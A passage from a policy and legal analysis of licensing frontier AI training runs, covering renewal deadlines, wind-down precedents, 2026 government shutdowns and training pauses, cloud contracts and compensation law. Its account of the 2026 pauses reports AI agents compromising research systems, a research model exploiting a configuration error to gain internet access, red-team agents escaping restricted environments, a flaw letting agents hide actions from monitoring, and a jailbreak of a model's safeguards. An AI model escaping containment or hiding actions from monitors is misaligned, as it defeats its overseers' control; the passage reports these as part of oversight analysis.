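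Regulators also tend to extend wind-down dates. OFAC first allowed dealings with Lukoil's petrol stations outside Russia until 21 November 2025. It then extended the date to 13 December, as the law firm Thompson Hine noted, and later to 29 April 2026, according to Willkie's *OFAC amends Russia-related GL 128B and issues FAQ 1225 regarding its provisions* (2025). These extensions turned a 30-day authorisation into one of more than six months. They may have been sensible, because closing thousands of petrol stations abruptly would have hurt motorists and workers, but a developer that expected the same treatment would have little reason to prepare for a stop.

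### Goods in transit and grounded aircraft

US export rules often include a savings clause for goods already on the way. When a new rule requires a licence for a product, shipments aboard a carrier on the day it takes effect can usually proceed under the old rule if they leave the country by a set date. Later shipments need a licence. The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil similarly let traders settle deals in the companies' shares and debt that they had placed before 4 p.m. on the day of the sanctions.

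Some licensing rules exempt unfinished work. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreign factories that used American equipment to make chips to Huawei's designs, but exempted chips already in production if they shipped by mid-September. This is the closest precedent for letting a developer complete a run. However, a half-made chip has little value, while a developer can resume a paused run from a checkpoint months later. A similar exemption for training would therefore need to cover only the step in progress and saving a final checkpoint.

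Aviation offers the narrowest permission. If an aircraft does not meet airworthiness requirements but may still be safe for one flight, the Federal Aviation Administration can issue a special flight permit that allows the operator only to take it to a repair base or a place of storage. The applicant has to describe the defect, the route and the crew, and the agency can add conditions or require an inspection.

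When the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, aircraft in the air could continue to their destinations. Airlines could then obtain permits to fly the empty aircraft to storage or maintenance. Later that month, a Southwest Airlines crew flying an empty MAX from Florida to storage in California had engine trouble, unrelated to the grounding, and returned safely. The ban on passengers meant that none were at risk. A permit to transfer a checkpoint to an escrow agent could similarly specify one route and one destination, require encryption and prohibit use of the model on the way.

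### Which rules fit a training run

| Rule | What the holder may do | Closest situation in training |
|---|---|---|
| Timely renewal | Continue on the old terms until the decision | Expiry with a renewal pending |
| Notice and a chance to comply | Continue while correcting the fault | A late report or missed filing |
| Partial clinical hold | Finish treatment for current patients, but enrol nobody new | A danger that the issuer can remove by restricting part of the run |
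| Full clinical hold | Only reach a safe state | Evidence that the model is dangerous |
| Wind-down licence | Close down in order | Final revocation, or expiry without an application |
| In-transit clause | Finish one shipment | The training step or save in progress |
| Special flight permit | Only reach a safe place | Moving the checkpoint to escrow |

The main weakness of the comparison with reactors is that a reactor's hazard stays roughly constant, while a training run's can grow. A reactor's licence limits its power, and although its parts age, one more month of operation changes little. The example run of 100,000 chips uses another 10^25 operations every five or six days, and the model may gain new abilities in sudden jumps, a risk that *Certified Safe* emphasises. Diablo Canyon's first reactor ran for 17 months past its licence date, which would be long enough for a developer to complete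 the 100-day run five times.

Stopping a reactor or a drug trial can also harm people outside the dispute. Californians might have lost electricity, and a cancer patient might have lost a drug that was working. Stopping a training run mainly harms the developer and its investors, so the public has less reason to want it to continue.

A wind-down or a special flight permit therefore suits a training run better than a rule that lets the holder finish. Timely renewal is still appropriate when the only problem is a slow decision.

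### When to apply for renewal

Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run and obtains a 120-day licence. Hardware faults and restarts make the run take 30 per cent longer, so it ends on day 130, 10 days after the licence expires. The issuer needs 60 days to review a renewal, the same period as in the Center for AI Policy's bill, and the developer wants another 20 days for questions or an appeal. It therefore needs to apply by day 40 (120 − 60 − 20).

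By then the developer may already see the delay. If the lost time is spread evenly, on day 40 the run will have reached the point planned for day 31. But if a serious fault causes the delay on day 90, a developer that applied only then would get its decision on day 150. Without timely renewal, the operator would have to stop the run on day 120, with only 10 days of training left, and the chips would stand idle for 30 days at a cost of $180 million.

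The developer should therefore apply by day 40 even if the run is on schedule, and withdraw the application if the run finishes in time. It should also add the results of each new checkpoint test to the application, since a review based only on the first 40 days would miss the most capable versions of the model. Entergy similarly had to report changes to the Indian Point plant while its application was pending.

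The operator's calendar would look like this:

- Day 25: remind the developer that the application is due in 15 days.
- Day 40: obtain the issuer's written acknowledgement that the application is complete.
- Day 100: check whether the issuer has decided.
- Day 120: continue only with a renewed licence or a letter from the issuer confirming that the old one remains in force. Otherwise, carry out a clean stop.

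A reactor's owner has to apply for renewal when one-eighth of a 40-year licence remains. In this example the developer has to apply with two-thirds of the licence remaining, because the term is too short relative to the review. A 150-day licence would cover the delayed run without renewal. With a 180-day licence, the application would not be due until day 100, by which time a run on schedule would have finished.

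Longer reviews would make short licences unworkable. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA originally had 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. If training reviews lengthened in the same way, the application to renew a 120-day licence would be due 80 days before the run began. Longer runs would have the same effect. At Epoch AI's frontier growth rate of 40 per cent a year, a 100-day run would grow to 140 days a year later, and a 30 per cent delay would extend it to 182 days.

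### The objection that timely renewal rewards delay

Timely renewal removes the regulator's deadline and gives applicants a reason to apply even if they expect to lose. Indian Point supports the criticism about regulators. The criticism about applicants arose at Diablo Canyon, where Mothers for Peace (2023), a local group opposed to the plant, and other organisations objected to treating a late application as timely. They pointed out that PG&E wanted to file 10 months before the first licence ended, when the rule required five years. The NRC's standard review schedule was 18 months, so the agency could expect the reactor to run past the licence's original end date.

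The objection is stronger for training, because a run can finish during a short delay. If the issuer in the example took 90 days instead of 60, it would decide on day 130, as the run finished, and a refusal would come too late to prevent the training.

Timely renewal can come with conditions. The NRC protects only licensees that file a sufficient application, and it made Entergy complete safety commitments before the interim period began. It also kept the power to suspend or revoke the licence for a serious safety concern. An issuer of AI training licences could likewise reject an empty application within days and order a stop whenever a test result justified it.

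Ending every licence on its expiry date would have a worse effect. An issuer could stop a run by not acting on a renewal application, without giving reasons or allowing an appeal. Honest applicants would suffer for the issuer's delay, and a government could delay deliberately to put pressure on a developer.

While a late renewal is pending, the old computing limit would still apply, and the right to continue would end if a checkpoint far outperformed the developer's predictions. The limit would not hold up a run delayed by hardware faults, which needs more time but no extra operations. If the issuer misses its deadline by 30 days, the case should pass automatically to the appeal body, so that the interim period doesn't last for years.

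### Longer terms, run licences, milestones and company licences

The simplest way to avoid a lapse is to issue a longer licence. A one-year licence would cover a 100-day run even if the run took three times as long as planned. But the issuer would then rely on evidence from before the run began, and would have to revoke the licence to intervene. Revocation is slower than letting a licence expire, since the issuer would normally have to give notice and reasons.

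A licence tied to the run would end when the developer finished the described training or reached the computing limit, so a 30-day delay would not matter. The Center for AI Policy's bill partly follows this approach. As thezvi describes it, the training permit covers one particular system, and the agency considers the maximum compute, the schedule and the developer's plan for a full halt if capabilities depart from predictions. The developer would need a new permit to add features, so a change of plan halfway through could still interrupt the run. The licence should also have a final date, perhaps day 180 in the example, so that a developer could not pause a run for years and resume it under an old approval.

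Milestone approvals would divide the run into stages, with tests before each new stage. The MacroGenics trial was similar. The company planned to treat about 20 patients, and could add 20 more only if the drug had shown enough activity. For training, the issuer could set milestones at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the planned computing. If each review stopped the run for two days, the three reviews would cost $36 million, or 6 per cent of the example run. The reviews would give the issuer recent evidence for each decision, which neither a longer term nor a run licence does. They would have to be fast, though, and *Certified Safe* lists reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems for an approval regime.

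A company licence would cover the developer as a whole, including its security, testing methods and record. The cloud operator could enforce it simply by closing the account. But one lapse would stop every run the developer had in progress, which would do far more damage than losing a single permit. Regulators and operators could also learn little from the licence about whether a given model was dangerous.

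Pretraining has a planned end, so it is best to license each run, with milestones for the largest models. A yearly company licence would work better for reinforcement learning, which has no clear end, if combined with testing each model in training every 30 days.

The two approvals should have different rules for when the issuer misses a decision deadline. The company licence concerns matters that change slowly, so applying for renewal on time can keep it in force. With the same review and margin, the application would be due on day 285. The 30-day tests exist to detect changes in the model, so a missed decision should not count as approval. The developer could continue for a few days while the issuer examined the results. If the issuer still had not decided, the operator would carry out a clean stop and hold the checkpoint.

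## The AI shutdowns and training pauses of 2026

No government has yet revoked a licence during a training run, but two kinds of event in 2026 came close. In June the US government forced Anthropic to take two released models offline, and the controls lasted 18 days. Later in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. The June order shows how a sudden government stop works in practice, though it applied to models already in use. The developers chose the training pauses themselves, and no licence issuer had to enforce them through a cloud operator.

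### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. The main events were:

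- 11 June: Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026).
- 12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington: officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
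- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- 12 June, about 10 p.m.: both models were offline for every customer.
- 26 June: the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations.
- 30 June: the department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement would last "until further notice", and a breach could bring civil and criminal penalties. He explained how to apply but not why a licence was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would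 at least have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three of the department's own advisory opinions had put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House hearing that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none were required to (S&P Global, 2026).

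### Why everyone lost access

On its face, the order did not apply to American users. Anthropic cut them off as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign countries would not have been enough, because under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. For the same reason, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

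Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it altogether. If so, officials got the result they wanted without ordering it openly. If not, they caused a worldwide shutdown by failing to ask how the company would comply. Customers had no warning in either case.

An order in the same terms could stop a training run without mentioning training. The developer would have to remove foreign engineers from the run at once, and it might not have enough staff left to continue safely. The legal argument for applying such an order to engineers would also be stronger than it was for applying one to Fable 5's users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a customer's prompt releases the model, because the customer never sees the weights,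 but considers access to the weights probably a release. Employees who work on a training run may have that access.

Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June order, companies could need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure, which could include the operator's staff. An issuer that wants a run stopped should therefore name the run and order it stopped. If the issuer only wants to keep certain people away from the model, it should give the operator enough time to reassign them, because a deadline of a few hours would force the operator to halt the run without being ordered to.

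### Notice, approval and the alleged flaw

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. A source close to the company told Axios that the 1 p.m. call contained no details of the threat, but officials said they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source familiar with the calls who says the company dismissed the concerns, and a source close to Anthropic who says it never refused to fix anything. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or remove the model and that he refused.

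Some of these claims are compatible, since there could have been long calls in the morning and a 90-minute ultimatum in the afternoon. The 90 minutes seem to have applied to a demand that Anthropic act voluntarily. That deadline passed at about 2:30 p.m., and the binding order arrived almost three hours later with no compliance period. An operator in a similar position should record separately when an official first asked for a stop and when a legal order arrived. The request may justify preparing a checkpoint, but only the order changes what the operator is allowed to do.

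The second dispute is over whether the government had approved the release. One source told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the launch several times and that the government "did not object". Demir (2026), relaying Axios, goes further, reporting that the government had finished its tests and approved the launch. Anthropic's statement on the day, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describes weeks of testing with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, but does not claim that anyone gave permission.

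There may have been no formal approval to grant. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. A training licence would settle this kind of dispute if the issuer put the approval and its conditions in writing and the operator kept a copy.

The third dispute concerns the flaw itself. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Officials believed the method gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

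Anthropic stood to gain from that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the response was out of proportion to the findings, though she had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick's letter included no evidence, and officials made most of their case through anonymous briefings. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of the flaw, but it does not rule out a concern based on information the government kept secret.

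The flaw may not have been the only reason for the order. An official told Axios that Mythos-level models would have to go through the administration until the government's own security was strong enough, a condition that no repair to Fable 5 could have met. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been in conflict with Anthropic for months, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

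The June order is therefore a real example of a problem that a cloud operator would face with any revocation. Even an operator that had read the letter could not have worked out how much the order was based on safety, secret intelligence or hostility towards the company.

### How the controls ended

The department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so the less restricted model came back first, but only to users the government had chosen. A training regulator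 could similarly let a known group of staff test a held model before allowing training to resume.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane, his letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that the department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

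The department ended the case by dropping the licence requirement rather than granting a licence through the procedure in its first letter. It reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but published no detailed terms and set no criteria for doing so. The letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A developer whose training licence returned on such terms could not safely plan the rest of its run, because the issuer could stop it again over a promise the two sides understood differently.

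If the 100,000 chips in the example run stood idle for 18 days at $6 million a day, the stop would cost $108 million. In June, the loss fell on a commercial service and its customers instead. Anthropic did not have to protect a half-finished job, and it could offer customers another model during the stop.

### What cloud resellers had to do

Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic, but customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and that access ended too. The three cloud operators were reselling a finished model in this case. Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on the platforms it controls, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes, and promised to re-enable the three clouds as quickly as possible. Cloud customers therefore had to wait both for the government and for their reseller to be reconnected.

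Switching off a model at its source may not cleanly stop every request to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check for software that called the models under another name, fell back to them automatically or reached them through a managed service or secondary platform. It also recommended recording when access ended and which model replaced it. A cloud operator that blocks restarts after a clean stop similarly needs to search for jobs that would load the checkpoint under a different label.

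The government negotiated with Anthropic over the order, and nobody was required to notify the customers, according to Spencer Fane. Any licensing scheme that relies on operators could have the same problem. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, could leave a cloud operator uninformed, because the bill requires the Secretary to serve it only on the developer.

Amazon's role complicates the earlier doubt about whether an operator would act against a valuable customer. Amazon reported the flaw to Anthropic and then to the government, even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over a decade. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and accounts differ on whether the government had asked it for feedback on the model. The case suggests that an operator may report a problem with a developer's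 model despite financial ties to the developer, and that the developer may then suspect the operator's motives.

### The summer training pauses

The first long halts to frontier training in 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training jobs used to run software. It soon restored the service with new restrictions, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. As part of this response, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

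The pause was narrow. OpenAI's newsletter post *Pacing our model development* says it did not cover all research, training or customer products. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold on 18 August, while the company tested safeguards and the behaviour of models in smaller runs. OpenAI described the run as "planned", so the hold may have delayed its start rather than interrupted it. A delayed start is much easier to manage than a stop halfway through, because the developer has no partly trained model to protect and can more easily give the chips other work.

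Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some of its training environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with during reinforcement learning. Pausing only the riskier environments is more targeted than stopping a whole run, but a cloud operator could not do this because it cannot see which tasks the model is attempting.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar amount. On 7 August it found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. In the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about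 85 per cent of the decline.

By these numbers, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. If a developer could reuse chips at the same rate during a 30-day hold on the example run, the cost of idle chips would drop from $180 million to about $27 million. That is probably too optimistic for a licensed run, because a single run may occupy every chip that a developer rents from one operator, whereas Astra had a modest share of a large pool. Replacement work is also worth less than the work it displaces, or the developer would have been doing it already.

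The same figures show a weakness in stopping one run at a time. OpenAI's researchers moved to other models, so restricting Astra hardly reduced total training. Under a licensing regime, a developer could respond to a suspension by speeding up a second run, perhaps one just below the licence threshold. The issuer might accept this if it was worried about one model, but if it was worried about the developer's security, it would have to tell the operator that the order covered the whole account.

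OpenAI's new monitoring rules include a default that licence issuers could copy. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its systems detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole sequence takes about an hour, roughly the time that a clean stop needs. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it watches.

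### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A ban on training alone would have allowed internal use to continue.

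During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed, and blocked internet access during the training that followed. The pause therefore improved security, and a licence issuer could require a similar test during a hold.

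OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A developer that pauses voluntarily can restart on its own judgement, but after a suspension for danger, the issuer or an independent tester should confirm the repairs before the operator lets the developer use the chips again.

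## Who pays for the lost compute

OpenAI chose its own pauses and absorbed their cost. When an issuer ends a licence, the developer, the cloud operator and the issuer can each argue that somebody else should pay. The amount in dispute depends on which loss they count. Suppose the example run, which costs $6 million a day, stops on day 60 of 100.

- **Compute already spent.** The developer has paid $360 million. It loses that money only if somebody deletes the checkpoint or the file proves unusable.
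- **Reserved chips.** The remaining 40 days are worth $240 million, less whatever the operator earns by re-letting the chips. If the operator needs 10 days to find new customers and they pay $1.50 per chip-hour instead of $2.50, it earns $108 million over the other 30 days, and the loss falls to $132 million.
- **Delay.** This is the hardest loss to measure. If the finished model would have earned $100 million a month in extra profit, a 45-day hold would cost about $150 million, or more if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

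A developer with 40 days of training left pays for 40 days of compute if it gives up the chips and later rents others, but for 80 days if it keeps paying for idle chips for 40 days before resuming.

### Suspension terms in present contracts

Large AI computing contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the reserved chips whether or not it uses them. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out AI chips, earned the vast majority of its revenue this way in early 2025. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion, including up to $6.5 billion for training OpenAI's next models.

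CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is public apart from some redacted terms. CoreWeave may suspend service only for a few listed reasons, which include a court order and a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. OpenAI then owes nothing for the service it does not receive, unless its own breach is the sole cause. OpenAI promised to obey all applicable laws, so a missed safety report could count as a breach. A model that unexpectedly became dangerous or a politically motivated order probably would not count as one.

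In those cases CoreWeave would bear the loss on the reserved chips. It must use its best efforts to restart the service during a hold, so it could not easily reduce that loss by promising the chips to another customer. If the government's action interrupts the service for 30 days, OpenAI can probably cancel the order under the force majeure clause, which covers events outside a party's control.

When a licence expires, CoreWeave may not receive a demand from anyone. The agreement does not let CoreWeave suspend or terminate the service for unlawful use by OpenAI; CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover the resulting claims. CoreWeave could argue that a law against hosting unlicensed runs was a government restriction under the force majeure clause, but that clause is meant for unforeseeable events, and the expiry date is known from the licence. A licensing law should therefore require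 the operator to stop an unlicensed run, regardless of its contract.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, favours the operator much more. CoreWeave may suspend service on a government order without liability, and Meta's fees stop only after the interruption has lasted a set period, whose length the companies redacted. If CoreWeave terminates the contract because Meta failed to correct a breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less any income from renting the capacity to others. On the assumptions above, Meta would owe $132 million for the last 40 days.

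Under the standard customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS can suspend a customer whose activity might expose AWS to liability, and the customer owes whatever AWS bills for the suspension period. AWS may choose to bill for that period only if it reinstates the account, so a developer that won its licence back could be charged when a permanently banned developer would not be.

AWS can also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities", which could include an informal request by telephone. In that case, its usual promise to leave a customer's data in place for 30 days after termination does not apply. A developer with no other copy of its checkpoint could then lose $600 million instead of $240 million, and AWS accepts no liability for the value of the data. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI also provides for zero retention of customer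 data, subject to the law. A contract for a licensed run needs to replace such terms with a duty to preserve the checkpoint.

A frontier developer would normally negotiate its own terms, since AWS's off-the-shelf products are too small. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* describes advance reservations of AI chips for up to 182 days and 256 machines, or about 2,000 chips if each machine holds eight. Smaller developers, or those renting extra chips for experiments, would face these terms:

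- Customers pay for Capacity Blocks up front, as ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains, and cannot cancel them, according to AWS's *Cancel a Capacity Reservation* (2026).
- Customers have been able to cancel another type of reservation, booked for a future date, since June 2026, but a charge may apply (AWS's *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026)).
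- Customers cannot resell that second type, according to a copy of AWS's July 2026 terms published by ConductAtlas. A developer without a licence would have to rely on AWS to find another user.

All three agreements exclude claims for lost revenue, so the developer bears the cost of delay even if the operator stops the wrong job. OpenAI's agreement makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which might cover an operator that cut off a run without checking whether the order was real.

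### Whether losing a licence excuses payment

Under these contracts, force majeure usually does not excuse the developer from paying. It protects a party that cannot perform, and the developer's main duty is to pay. AWS's terms and the OpenAI agreement both exclude payment obligations from that protection, and the Meta agreement protects only CoreWeave.

Under the OpenAI agreement, who pays depends on who receives the order. If the issuer orders CoreWeave to stop, OpenAI stops paying fees unless its own breach was the sole cause. If the issuer orders only OpenAI to stop, the chips remain available and OpenAI keeps paying. The difference could shift up to $240 million from one company to the other. Developers would tend to bear the cost, since both the June 2026 order and the FRONTIER Act's procedure are directed at them. The contract should instead divide the cost according to why the licence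 ended.

General contract law is unlikely to excuse the developer from paying. New York law governs both CoreWeave agreements, and New York's highest court took a narrow view of such excuses in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987). Kel Kim had leased a building for a roller-skating rink and had to carry liability insurance. Its insurer withdrew during a national shortage of coverage, and it could not find a replacement. The court refused to excuse Kel Kim because the parties could have foreseen the problem and provided for it in the lease. A developer that signs a two-year contract for chips while holding a 120-day licence can foresee the end of the licence more easily than Kel Kim could foresee the insurance shortage.

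A training contract could state what the developer owes after each kind of lapse and how hard the operator must try to re-let the chips. Western Cloud Data, which runs Amazon's cloud region in Ningxia, China, already has a clause on accounts used for a business that needs a government licence or permit. The OpenAI agreement offers a model for the duty to re-let. If CoreWeave terminates for breach, it must use its best efforts to transfer or sell the servers and deduct the proceeds from OpenAI's debt. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough, the two chief executives must agree on what is sufficient.

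### Compensation from the US government

A developer that has to pay for idle chips may try to recover the money from the government. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The developer would find it hard to show that a licence is property.

In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a company challenged the government's 1989 decision to suspend and then revoke its federal permits to import assault rifles. The government had decided that the rifles were not suitable for sport. Mitchell Arms argued that the government had taken its right to sell them in the United States. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most such claims, awarded the company nothing because its hope of selling the rifles depended entirely on the permits and it had chosen to enter a heavily regulated business. Three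 years later the same court rejected a similar claim by importers whose permits ended because of an embargo on Chinese weapons, so a foreign policy motive does not by itself create a right to payment.

In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), the company had fitted out a 369-foot trawler to catch mackerel and herring and had obtained the federal permits to do so. Congress then cancelled the permits and barred vessels of that size from the fishery. The trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that owning a ship does not include a right to fish in waters that the government controls.

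By the same reasoning, a developer may own its software and have a valid contract for chips without owning a right to train above the licensing threshold. The trawler case also suggests that the government could end a single company's project without paying, even after the company had built expensive equipment for it. An operator that had built a data centre for one licensed customer would be in a similar position.

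The rental contract is no stronger a basis for a claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, so Omnia lost a contract to buy steel cheaply. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract. A hold of a few months probably would not count as a taking either, since the Court ruled in 2002 that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically one. A developer that successfully challenged a revocation under the Administrative Procedure Act could get its licence back, but not money damages.

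The checkpoint is a better basis for a claim. The Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and held in 2015, in a case about raisins, that the government must pay when it physically takes goods. If officials seized a checkpoint for their own use, the developer would have a serious case for recovering the $360 million or more that the checkpoint cost. If they ordered the developer to delete it as dangerous, they could rely on older decisions such as *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), which let Virginia destroy diseased cedar trees, without paying for their value, to protect nearby apple orchards. No court has decided which line of cases applies to an AI model.

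### Claims under investment treaties

Foreign companies can sometimes also bring claims before an international tribunal, under treaties that many states have signed with each other. These tribunals have been more willing to compensate for a lost permit.

The best-known example is *Tecmed v. Mexico*. In 1996 a Spanish company, Tecmed, bought a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo, Mexico. Its operating permit needed renewal every year. In November 1998 the environmental authority refused to renew it and ordered the site to close, citing breaches of the permit. The tribunal found that the breaches had not seriously endangered health or the environment, and that local political opposition had driven the decision. It held that Mexico had in effect expropriated the landfill and had treated the investor unfairly. It awarded Tecmed about $5.5 million of the $52 million claimed, plus interest,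 to cover the purchase price, later investment and two years of profit.

If a tribunal took the same approach to a training licence, the state could owe compensation for refusing to renew it, even though the licence had a fixed end date. The tribunal would also look at the real reason for the refusal, which an operator cannot do. The award would be closer to what the developer had spent than to what it hoped to earn. It would also come late. Tecmed waited four and a half years, and an unfinished model would be worth very little after that long.

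Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its product. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2005, reasoning that a non-discriminatory rule adopted for a public purpose and with due process is not expropriation unless the government has made the investor specific commitments. A training licence might contain such a commitment, so the issuer should write the grounds for ending a run into it.

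A developer that only rents chips may also struggle to show that it has an investment in the host state, though the owner of the data centre could easily do so. Some investment treaties exclude measures taken for national security. If an international body issued the licence, the developer might have no state to sue, and the body itself would usually be immune from suit in national courts. A treaty creating such a body would need its own claims procedure.

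### How each payment rule changes behaviour

The simplest rule is that the developer always pays. This gives the developer a strong reason to apply for renewal early and keep its audits up to date, and it matches what most contracts already provide. But it also discourages developers from reporting worrying test results, because a developer could lose $240 million by reporting one and could finish the run by keeping quiet. The licence issuer would lose nothing by being slow or careless.

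An issuer that had to pay for wrongful revocations would probably check its orders more carefully. If it stopped the wrong run for 45 days, it would owe $270 million for the idle chips.

One objection to making issuers pay for lost compute is that they would become too timid to act. Suppose a test result suggests a 1 per cent chance that a model will cause $100 billion in damage. Stopping 100 such runs for 45 days each would cost $27 billion and prevent, on average, one $100 billion disaster, so stopping them is the right policy. But an agency that had to compensate the developers of the 99 harmless models would soon exhaust its budget, and its officials would learn to wait for stronger evidence.

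Whether the issuer pays should depend on what it knew when it acted. It would owe nothing if the evidence justified the stop, even if later tests cleared the model. It would pay if it had no evidence, stopped the wrong run, missed its own deadline or acted for an improper reason. These grounds for payment give an honest official no reason to hesitate over a dangerous model. The money should come from the state's general budget, so that one mistake doesn't cripple the issuer.

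A tribunal would have to see the evidence to apply this rule, including any the government wanted to keep secret. Keeping the checkpoint in escrow would help, because independent testers could repeat the disputed test. The rule would also deny compensation to a developer whose model caused a reasonable false alarm, which is the strongest argument for a shared fund.

### Protecting an operator that obeys

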